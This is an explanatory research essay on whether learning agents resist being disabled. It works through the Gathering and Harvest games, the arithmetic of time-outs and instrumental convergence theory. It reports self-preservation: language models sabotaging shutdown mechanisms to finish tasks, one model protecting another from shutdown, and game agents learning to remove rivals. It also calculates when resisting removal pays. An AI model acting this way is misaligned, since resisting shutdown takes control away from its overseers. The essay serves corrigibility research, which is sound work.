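# Do learning agents resist being shut down by other agents?

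## The question and the terms it needs

Gathering is a simple computer game in which two agents, programs that choose their own moves, walk around a small grid and collect apples. An agent gets one point for each apple it picks up, and a new apple grows in the same place some time later. Each agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a fixed number of steps, called its time-out. Hits don't change the score. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game to study how conflict arises between programs that learn.

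A time-out still lowers an agent's score, because the agent picks no apples while it is out. So an agent might learn to avoid the beam even though it gets no direct reward for doing so. The question here is whether agents that learn in a shared environment, where one can disable another, learn to prevent their own disabling when no reward term rewards this. Disabling means any act by which one agent stops, removes, resets, locks out or overrides another, temporarily or permanently. A reward term is one component of the rule that assigns points. Behaviour counts as shutdown resistance if it lowers the agent's chance of being disabled and occurs because it lowers that chance.

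The apples make the setting look more artificial than it is. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites automated trading and cyber defence as areas where artificial agents increasingly encounter each other.

### Reinforcement learning with several learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It starts with more or less random moves and shifts towards those that have led to more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn this way in the same environment, each from its own reward or from one they share.

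The standard model of such an environment is a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. In Gathering, the state is where the agents and apples are and which agents are in time-out. Each agent has eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. It sees only part of the state, a window of the grid around and ahead of it.

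A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions: for anything it might observe, the policy gives a probability for each action. "Walk to the nearest apple, and fire if the rival stands straight ahead" would be a policy in words. The return is what the agent tries to make large, namely the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, which makes an apple 100 steps away worth about 0.37 of an apple now. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be worth almost nothing. A time-out harms an agent only by keeping it from picking apples later, so an agent with a very low discount factor has little reason to dodge or to fire.

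The agents in Gathering learn by a method called Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows if it takes action a in situation s, and it corrects the estimate from experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and s′ is the next situation. The term in brackets is the reward the agent received plus the best it can now expect, minus what it had expected before. The formula has no term for beams or time-outs, so stepping out of the line of fire can end up with a high Q-value only because more apples came after it.

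Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two kinds of learner for settings with several learning agents, and the field still uses the distinction. An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions only and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A joint action learner observes what every agent does and estimates the value of each combination of actions. In Gathering, an independent learner's table needs 8 estimates per situation, and a joint action learner's needs 64. With five agents and the same eight actions, the joint table would need 32,768 per situation. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives this exponential growth as the reason joint action learning becomes intractable at even moderate size. Leibo and colleagues used independent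 learners.

The word "independent" is slightly misleading. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an independent learner ignores the other agents, yet the values it learns depend on what they did during training. Because the others are also learning, its environment keeps changing, so Claus and Boutilier could not assume that its estimates would ever settle. An independent learner can come to keep away from a rival without any model of the rival as something with aims, so "avoids" here describes only a pattern of moves.

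### Disabling, resisting, protecting

Suppose agents A, B and C share a grid. If A fires at B, A is disabling a rival. If B steps out of the line of fire, B is resisting its own disabling. If C, which nobody has targeted, knocks A out before A can hit B, C is protecting a third agent. All three behaviors can occur within a few seconds of play, and reports about AI systems tend to treat them as one behavior under headings like "self-preservation".

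Agents benefit from disabling others and from resisting being disabled under different conditions, though. If apples grow back faster than anyone can pick them, A gains nothing by removing B because apples aren't scarce, but B still loses apples whenever it sits in time-out, so it benefits from resisting. If B has no beam, A may still benefit from removing it, but A has nothing to resist. An experiment that counts shots therefore measures the tendency to remove competitors at least as much as any defensive behavior.

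Aiming and evading are also different skills. Leibo and colleagues varied how much past experience each agent could store and learn from, and agents with a larger store were less aggressive. Their explanation is that extra experience improves evasion more than aiming, so targets became harder to hit. This is plausible, but they measured how often agents fired and did not measure dodging directly.

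Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for disabling a rival: greed (remove the rival and have all the apples) and fear (the rival may remove you). A shot fired out of greed is plain disabling, but one fired because the rival was about to shoot would be resistance by way of disabling. The two shots look identical on a recording. Only a comparison can tell them apart, for instance between games with an armed rival and games with an unarmed one.

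Whether an agent benefits from protecting others depends on how reward is shared. If each agent keeps its own apples, C is better off with both A and B in time-out, and has no reward-based reason to rescue either. If the three share their apples, C gains from every teammate in play. An agent could therefore be good at dodging without ever protecting another, or protect others without protecting itself. There are more possible explanations when a language model protects another model. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into peer-preservation, in which a model acts to stop another model's shutdown without being told to. The researchers suggested that models may be reproducing human patterns of concern for others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Neither explanation would imply that the model resists its own shutdown.

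### What would count as evidence

If an agent in Gathering takes fewer hits late in training than it did early on, it might have learned to resist, or it might just have become better at fetching apples and be harder to hit because it moves faster. Four conditions separate these explanations, and the experiments differ considerably in how many they meet.

The behaviour must not be directly rewarded or penalised. A game that deducts a point each time an agent is hit trains evasion directly, so evasion is no more surprising there than apple-picking. The game Gathering meets this condition. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) clearly fails it, because its prompt tells language-model agents to look for ways of removing their competitors and adds, "The more agents removed, the more reward you can get." Agents that then remove others may be dangerous, but they are doing what the prompt recommends.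 The behaviour can still benefit the agent indirectly, by helping it collect more apples.

Resistance should also grow with training, or be missing in agents that trained without the incentive. The baseline is an untrained agent, which in Gathering picks among eight actions at random, so it fires on about one step in eight and sidesteps some beams by luck. To test the incentive, a second agent can be trained in a copy of the game where beams do nothing. If it sidesteps as often as an agent trained in the normal game, the beams' effects don't explain the sidestepping. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this comparison some theoretical support by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

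Whether a tendency appears to grow with training can depend on when it is measured. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, put the same 76 test questions to sixteen successive versions of one open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and counted answers with reasoning such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share was 25% after fine-tuning on examples, before reinforcement learning on checkable answers began. It reached 46% about 200 steps into the reinforcement learning and ended at 12%, so a study that stopped at step 200 would have reported a rise. The peak figure is also uncertain, because the two judge models that scored the answers agreed on only 55% of them at that point, close to chance. Alparslan and colleagues add that such an answer does not establish that the model has a corresponding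 goal.

Next, the behaviour should become less common when being disabled doesn't reduce the agent's reward. To test this in Gathering, one would set the time-out to zero steps and train again. Under the formal definition in *Agent Incentives* (2021), an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it would use its decision to control that variable as a tool for getting reward. In a diagram, a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision to the variable (whether it takes a hit) and from there to the reward (apples). A time-out of zero removes the arrow from hits to apples. If the agent still dodges, the dodging is a leftover habit or serves some other end.

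Finally, the behaviour must be aimed at the threat and not be a by-product of something else. A path in the diagram shows that control would be useful, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes that from intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. In Gathering, a useful sign would be that an agent gives up an apple within reach to leave the line of fire when the rival is facing it, but not when the rival is facing away.

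Tests of language models often fail to separate not shutting down from trying to prevent the shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests on seven current models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of work. In most of the failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model issued the next command for its task without refusing or postponing the shutdown. An agent that does this keeps working but does not interfere with the shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) separates the two requirements that a safe agent shut down on request and that it not try to prevent the request. Biyani and colleagues also sorted the reasons the models gave, which included unfinished work and doubts about who had sent the request, but they caution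 that a stated reason does not establish a motive.

### Learned in the game or brought to it

An agent in the game Gathering starts untrained, so everything it does after 40 million steps is something it learned from the game's apples and its rival. A researcher who wants to know why it behaves as it does can change one rule and train it again. This makes small games valuable evidence despite their size.

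A language-model agent, by contrast, has already learned from a large body of human text and from further training on many tasks. An experimenter then places it in a scenario that is usually new to it and that doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If it resists shutdown, that behaviour draws on what it learned earlier. The resistance might come from stories about machines that refuse to die, a habit of finishing tasks that earlier reinforcement learning strengthened, or the wording of the prompt. The experimenter cannot tell which from the scenario alone.

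*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports the largest test of this type, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad also cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to go about shutting down.

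Thorstad takes this as a reason not to read much into the original finding. One reply is that an unfinished task is the sort of thing that should make an agent resist, whoever set the task. Both can be right. The results show that models will work around a shutdown to pursue a goal in the prompt, but they give little evidence of whether any model has a standing tendency to do so across situations. Such a tendency would be closer to what a game agent would have learned.

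The two kinds of evidence can overlap. A language model could be trained by reinforcement learning in an environment it shares with rivals, and its behaviour there would be learned in the ordinary sense. If it has not been trained this way, the experimenter has to vary the scenario instead of the training, by removing the unfinished task, making the shutdown harmless, or replacing the threatening agent with one that has no power to act.

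### The older debate about a human and a switch

Most thinking about shutdown has concerned one machine and one human. Agrawal and colleagues trace the worry about shutdown back to Alan Turing. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the current vocabulary in 2015, calling an agent corrigible if, among other things, it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The best-known formal treatment since then is the off-switch game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent unsure of a human's preferences can act immediately or wait for the human's decision.

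The human in these models has the authority to press the button and doesn't compete with the agent, whereas the rival in Gathering has no authority and wants the same apples. An agent that learned to dodge the rival's beam would only be playing well. The same habit would be a problem if it led the agent to dodge a beam that someone had installed for good reason.

There is little research on shutdown with several agents. Agrawal and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that extends the off-switch question to more than one agent, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), and it leaves the effect of learning to future work. However, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) had already studied learning agents under the name "safe interruptibility", in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.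 They asked what happens when people occasionally override one of several learners, and pointed out that an agent may learn from other agents' interruptions as well as its own.

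## Why an agent gains by staying in play when nothing rewards it for doing so

What an agent can learn from being interrupted depends on how much reward it loses. In a game like Gathering, simple arithmetic gives both that loss and the gain from interrupting another agent.

### The cost of a time-out

Suppose an agent picks up r apples per step on average. Its return is then a geometric series with a simple sum:

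V = r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

An agent that picks an apple every five steps (r = 0.2), with γ = 0.99, has a value V of 20. If a rival's beam puts it in time-out for N steps, it earns nothing during that time and then carries on as before, so its value at the moment of the hit is γᴺV. (Gathering requires two hits, but this example assumes one.) For a time-out of 25 steps, 0.99²⁵ is about 0.778, so the value falls from 20 to about 15.56. The loss of about 4.44 is a little less than the five apples the agent would have picked, because later apples are discounted.

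Dodging has a cost too. If it takes one step in which the agent picks nothing, it costs 0.2, so it pays when

(reduction in the chance of removal) × 4.44 > 0.2

which means a reduction of more than about 4.5 percentage points. Going from a 10% chance to a 5% chance is just worth a step. Going from 10% to 6% isn't.

The picking rate r cancels out of this threshold, which is (1 − γ)/(1 − γᴺ). A good picker loses more in a time-out but also gives up more by standing idle, so it should dodge as readily as a poor one. The threshold depends only on how long the time-out lasts and how much the agent discounts the future. It rises to about 11 percentage points with γ = 0.9 and to 50 with γ = 0.5. Permanent removal lowers the threshold. At γ = 0.99, an agent that would never come back should give up a step for any reduction above one percentage point.

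Q-learning would approach these values if the rival's behaviour stayed the same and the agent tried every action often enough. In practice, the agent has to detect a difference of a fraction of an apple from noisy experience while the rival's behaviour keeps changing. It takes experiments to find out whether agents learn this difference.

### The gain from removing a rival

Suppose apples grow at 0.4 per step and two equally fast agents split them, so each gets 0.2. If one agent puts the other in time-out for 25 steps, it gets all 0.4. The extra 0.2 per step adds up to about 4.44 after discounting, which is the same amount the other agent loses. An agent gives up about 0.2 for each step it spends aiming, so a one-step shot is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4.5% chance of removing the rival.

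When there are more apples than two agents can pick, each still gets 0.2, because walking between apples takes time. An agent then gains nothing by removing its rival, but it still loses 4.44 if it is timed out. Scarcity therefore changes an agent's motive to disable its rival, but not how much it loses by being disabled. Leibo and colleagues did find that agents fired more where apples were scarcer.

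After discounting, a 25-step time-out counts as about 22.2 undiscounted steps. With this figure, other cases are easy to work out from the reward an agent gets with its rival present and the reward it would get alone.

| Situation | Apples per step, rival present | Apples per step, alone | Gain from removing the rival | Loss from own time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples, equal agents | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
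| Scarce apples, the slower agent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6.67 | 2.22 |
| Scarce apples, the faster agent | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.22 | 6.67 |
| Plentiful apples | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.44 |

When one agent is faster than the other, the slow agent has little to lose in a time-out and a lot to gain by removing the fast one, so it has more reason to aim at its rival than to dodge. The opposite is true for the fast agent.

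A rival that fires adds a motive to strike first, even where apples are plentiful. Say it removes the agent with probability h = 0.05 on every step that the agent is in play. The agent's value becomes

V = r / (1 − γ[1 − h(1 − γᴺ)])

which comes to about 9.5 instead of 20. If the agent knocks the rival out for 25 steps, it gets 25 safe steps, worth 4.44, and then returns to the old situation, worth 0.778 × 9.5. The total is about 11.9. The strike has gained the agent about 2.3 without taking a single apple from the rival, and it pays if the shot has better than about a 9% chance of succeeding. This is the motive that Leibo and colleagues call fear.

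Two agents with plentiful apples could therefore settle into both firing or neither firing, because each has a reason to fire only if the other does. The random moves at the start of training include shots, so both agents start learning under some threat of being shot.

### When the incentive disappears

If every agent receives the team's total, removing a teammate never raises anyone's reward, so agents have no motive to strike. The motive to dodge also disappears when apples are scarce, because the teammate picks whatever the absent agent would have picked. It remains when apples are plentiful, because the team loses the 0.2 per step that the absent agent would have picked. All this assumes that an agent keeps receiving the team's reward during its time-out. Otherwise, it loses reward by sitting out even when the team loses none.

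An agent loses nothing from a time-out that takes no time. The same is true if time passes in the game but isn't counted in learning, as when the learning rule skips interrupted steps.

An agent also has no reason to avoid a threat that it cannot influence. If the 5% chance of removal applies whatever the agent does, its value still falls to 9.5, but the values of all its actions fall together, so their ranking stays nearly the same. The agent becomes slightly less patient, with the same value it would have if there were no threat and its discount factor were 0.979 instead of 0.99.

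### From apples to other goals

All of this depends on the agent's reward being apples. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made a much broader claim, called instrumental convergence. They argued that certain intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this claim a mathematical form. Their measure, POWER, is defined for a state s of an environment with one agent:

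POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward for each state. V* is the return of the best policy for that goal, starting from s. E is the average over many possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a return into a reward per step, since the discount weights from the next step onwards (γ + γ² + …) add up to γ/(1 − γ).

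Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, who ran experiments with the POWER measure in 2022, suggest imagining that you will have a goal later but don't know yet what it will be. In the meantime, it would make sense to collect money, contacts and general knowledge. A state has high POWER if it is a good place to be while you wait to learn your goal.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. An agent that can reach any of nine states in one step and stay there has a POWER of 0.9.

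These averages depend on which goals are included. If the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore proved a result about "most" goals. If shutdown is the best outcome for a goal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state where the agent could settle produces a goal that favours staying on. Every goal that favours shutdown thus has at least one counterpart that doesn't, and usually many. If there are ten states where an agent could settle, including shutdown, only one in ten of the ways to distribute ten different rewards among them gives shutdown the highest.

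The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the score, the best policy for most such functions still avoids running straight into a ghost, because "game over" is a single state that the player can't leave. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that avoiding the end of a game is harmless, but the same incentive could lead a deployed agent to resist people who try to shut it down.

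This gives an agent a reason to survive, but not yet a reason to disable other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

Jacob Stavrianos, in a 2021 project that Alexander Turner supervised, studied the extreme case of constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. In a chess game between two beginners, both players have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes by playing well enough. As they improve, they make fewer mistakes to exploit, and their combined power shrinks. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant total of their rewards, and to exactly that total only when everyone is playing a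 best response to everyone else. Gathering is close to a constant-sum game when apples are scarce but far from one when they are plentiful, so the result doesn't cover agents whose goals differ without being directly opposed.

Harris and Suo studied this case. Their agents, H for human and A for AI, move around a small grid. A goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions. H learns the best policy for each of many goals while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policies and compute A's best policy against each of them. This reflects the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would be effectively fixed while it learned. Averaging over many pairs of goals gives each agent's POWER for each pair of positions.

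Harris and Suo control how related the two agents' goals are with a number β between 0 and 1. The agents get the same goal with probability β and independently drawn goals otherwise, so β is the correlation between their rewards. On a 3×3 grid, agents with identical goals had identical POWER in all 81 pairs of positions. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. For example, H had more POWER when A was stuck in a corner than when A stood in the centre. It took a β of about 0.2 to bring the correlation up to zero. Harris and Suo conclude that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete unless someone actively works to align them.

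The agents in that experiment couldn't touch or block each other, which makes the result more striking, but the way their goals are set up probably explains a good deal of it. Harris and Suo note that each reward depends on both agents' positions, so every move by A presents H with a completely different set of rewards. Each agent therefore has a stake in where the other stands, even though their goals are unrelated. In Gathering, a rival's position affects an agent only through apples and beams. "Unrelated goals" on the grid are thus more closely linked than two goals chosen independently in ordinary life, such as one person's wish to bake bread and another's to learn the piano.

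A larger experiment comes closer to the case of one agent disabling another. Harris and Suo put the agents in a maze of 31 cells, then added a rule that they couldn't occupy the same cell. The rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other, so both did better apart, but it made conflict between far-sighted agents worse. A's POWER was highest where A was two steps from being able to trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H's POWER was very low there. When Harris and Suo varied the discount factor, the effect appeared fairly abruptly above a certain level. This fits the arithmetic for Gathering, where an agent with a low discount factor gains little from a rival's absence.

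To block the corridor, A has to stand at its mouth, which takes away its own freedom to move. In a discussion of the results, Harris explained that A preferred to keep its own options open rather than actually trap H. It was still valuable for A to be able to trap H if some goal called for it.

These experiments measure how good a position is for an agent, not whether the agent resists being shut down. They also rule out one form of resistance, because H's policy is frozen before A starts to learn, so H can't learn to stay out of the corridor. Letting both agents adapt would be more realistic, but there may then be several stable outcomes, in which case POWER would have no single value. The grids are also tiny, and the policies are computed optima. Harris and Suo say that their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples", and that they have shown these effects can occur but have not characterised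 when they do.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. An agent in Gathering sees only part of the grid and follows the best policy it has found so far, which may not be optimal.

Researchers have made two attempts to close this gap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the tendency to a range of decision-makers that fall short of optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), starts from the fact that many goals are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. It proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely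 to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

That proof depends heavily on the assumption that a trained agent has a goal at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that this replaces one idealisation with another, and cites a warning from Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, that trained policies do not optimise reward. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever inside the agent led to it, which need not produce an agent that pursues reward.

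The arithmetic about time-outs applies fairly directly to the Q-learners in Gathering, because they estimate their return and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate. A language model usually chooses its next word without computing such an estimate, so we can't predict its behaviour from a reward function in the same way.

### How much can instrumental convergence predict?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption of a reward at each step. The agent instead has preferences over final outcomes, which are drawn at random without favouring any outcome, and it chooses whatever gives the best expected result. A destroyed agent cannot influence the outcome, so it faces one fixed set of odds. A surviving agent could normally get the same odds by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Survival is therefore never worse if the agent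 gives up nothing to survive, and an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose it.

Power in general is harder to rank. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first, a veto, lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second, a boost, lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the veto, which avoids it for certain, while the boost would avoid it five times in six. An agent that cares about getting only one outcome does better with the boost, which gives it that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. Which ability confers more power therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents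 with unknown goals will choose.

He thinks the idea has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power is attractive for almost any goal. When there are many agents and none can hope for that much power, we may learn "relatively little" from it. The shared environments discussed here are usually like this.

This seems right about disabling rivals, but less so about avoiding one's own removal. The argument for survival requires only that staying in play keeps options open and takes little effort. The argument for disabling others also requires that agents compete for power, and Tarsney doesn't settle when they do. His counterexample is a group of friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would each give way to anyone who suggested something else. Each has complete power over the pizza, and none would gain by getting rid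 of the others. Similarly, agents with plenty of apples gain nothing by removing each other, even if they aren't friends.

Philosophers have also questioned whether the premise is strong enough. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would have some biases, such as towards leaving less to chance and preserving their present desires. But he argues that disempowering others need not preserve an agent's options, because it leaves the agent fewer others to interact with.

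Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Predicting catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad likewise argues that the usefulness of self-preservation doesn't by itself establish that shutting down AI systems will be catastrophically difficult.

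Thorstad also criticises the way Turner and colleagues count goals. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that going there is optimal for most goals. Either we can solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that moving among many slightly different harmless states is no better than being switched off. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which implies that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

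The swapping argument has a related weakness. An agent acts on the goals it has, whatever it would do if they were rearranged. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and is strongly against robbing her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but Thorstad couldn't easily have been that person. Similarly, training doesn't assign rewards at random.

The counting objections succeed against a prediction made without any knowledge of an agent's goals. The best reply is that the agent's reward is known in a game like Gathering. The agent loses 4.44 in reward from a time-out, however many states the designer adds to the time-out room, because none of them contains apples. The same reasoning applies to any agent trained on tasks that it can complete only while it is running.

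That reply supports the modest claim that the incentive to stay in play has a definite size and can be outweighed by other considerations. If a dodge is certain to work, a fine of more than about 4.2 points would cancel the motive to avoid a 25-step time-out, and a fine of more than 19.8 would cancel the motive to avoid permanent removal. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that the classic case for catastrophe relies heavily on AI systems being able to take over very easily, and that their trade-offs become much more complex without that assumption. In these games, sidestepping a beam takes only one step, so the trade-off is about as favourable to resistance as it could be.

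## Agents that learn to remove their rivals

Leibo and colleagues tested whether agents learn to remove their rivals in Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples and can shoot a rival to put it in time-out. An agent that would gain by removing its rival may still never learn to do so, because shooting uses a step now and the extra apples come later. The researchers varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a time-out lasts, the two things that determine how much a shot is worth.

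### Scarcity and time-outs in Gathering

Two agents trained against each other for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values instead of storing them in a table. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. At first the agents chose every move at random. The share of random moves then fell to 10%, so even an agent with no use for its beam would fire it on about one step in 80.

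Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired, relative to the time both were in play. After training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less where apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When firing rates changed later, they almost always rose.

Longer time-outs make conflict more harmful to the target but not to the agent that fired, so they may not discourage firing. An agent that understood how its rival learns might hold back to avoid teaching it to fire, but independent learners don't reason about each other's learning.

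This is good evidence that agents learn to disable each other because it gets them more apples, since they fire less when removing a rival gains them less. It is weaker evidence that they aim at each other, because the measure counts all shots, including misses.

Leibo and colleagues also had peaceful and aggressive policies play each other in every combination to work out what kind of game the agents were facing. The peaceful policies had been trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and the aggressive ones with scarce apples and long time-outs. Where individual and shared interests conflicted, the average scores usually formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones, but each agent did better by being aggressive, whatever the other did.

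Agents had two motives for aggression, greed and fear. The motive was greed when the rival was peaceful, because an aggressor could then take all the apples. It was fear when the rival was aggressive. Firing back then worked better than simply picking apples, because the two agents kept removing each other in turn and each got some time alone, which a peaceful agent never did. However, the peaceful agents had been trained in settings where being hit did little harm, so they had little reason to learn to dodge. A peaceful agent that was good at dodging might have done better.

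Agents with a higher discount factor also fired more often, except where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. Agents were less aggressive when their store of experience held a million steps instead of the default 100,000.

Agents with larger networks fired more, possibly because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Results from a second game, Wolfpack, support this explanation. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both are rewarded if both are nearby when one catches it. Hunting together is the harder skill in this game, and wolves with larger networks did it more. Larger networks therefore seem to help agents learn whichever behaviour is more complicated, rather than make them more aggressive in general, so a less capable agent might leave its rival alone only because it can't aim.

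### Twelve agents and a supply they can destroy

Apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a game in which agents can destroy the supply. They called it the commons game, but later researchers usually call it Harvest. The chance that an empty spot regrows its apple on each step depends on how many apples are within two squares of it: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. Once agents have picked an area bare, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

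Twelve agents play, and each learns independently from the apples it collects. Agents can fire a beam, and a single hit puts the target in time-out for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly. Similar earlier experiments with people let participants pay to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues used a time-out instead because it affects play within the game, not just the scores.

Training went through three phases:

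- **Up to about episode 900**, the agents got better at finding apples, and apples stayed plentiful. The agents quickly stopped tagging each other, because it brought them no benefit.
- **From about episode 900**, they were so good at picking that they stripped the map. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.
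- **From about episode 1,500**, conflict broke out and the harvest recovered. Agents first learned to tag others when apples were very scarce, and then did so at higher and higher levels of abundance. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level.

This sequence is stronger evidence of learning than a steady rise in tagging would be. The agents had the beam from the start, stopped using it while apples were plentiful, and started again only when removing a rival benefited them. The rules stayed the same throughout, and apples became scarce because the agents got better at picking them.

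Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and on average they collected their rewards considerably earlier than agents that could tag. The beam therefore contributed a good deal to the recovery.

### Why removing agents raised the harvest

The agents picked more apples in total when time-outs always kept some of them from harvesting, because the apples had time to grow back.

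A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a patch has ten spots for apples, all close enough together to count as neighbours. The number of apples it regrows per step depends on how many are standing:

| Apples standing | Chance that an empty spot regrows | Apples regrown per step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.08 |
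| 0 | 0% | 0 |

Six agents that each pick an apple every ten steps take 0.6 apples per step. Apples never regrow that fast, so on average the agents would strip the patch in about 36 steps, after picking about 21 apples. Three agents take only 0.3 apples per step. Apples can regrow at that rate while the patch has between three and seven left, so unless they are unlucky, three agents could keep picking for the whole episode and collect about 300 apples.

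With 25-step time-outs, the agents have to land a hit about every eight steps to keep three of the six out. Aiming also helps the apple supply a little, because an agent that is aiming isn't picking. Each agent removes rivals to get more apples for itself, and the supply recovers as a side effect.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports rewards for a two-agent version of Harvest. Peaceful agents sometimes waited for apples to regrow, and each earned about 0.3 per step. An attacker that stunned its rival and took every apple earned about 0.9, while its victim earned about −0.01 because a time penalty of 0.01 per step continued while it was stunned. When both agents attacked, each earned about 0.06. An attacker and its victim together earned almost 50% more than two peaceful agents, while two attackers earned about a fifth as much as the peaceful pair. The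 attackers also harvested differently from the peaceful agents, so stunning may not account for the whole difference.

The commons game shows a similar pattern with more agents. After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that used the beam to tag others earned more than agents that didn't, no matter how many of the others tagged. The only stable outcome was for all twelve to tag. But the group earned the most in total when five agents tagged and seven didn't, so some removal helped the group, and the agents' incentives led to more of it than was best.

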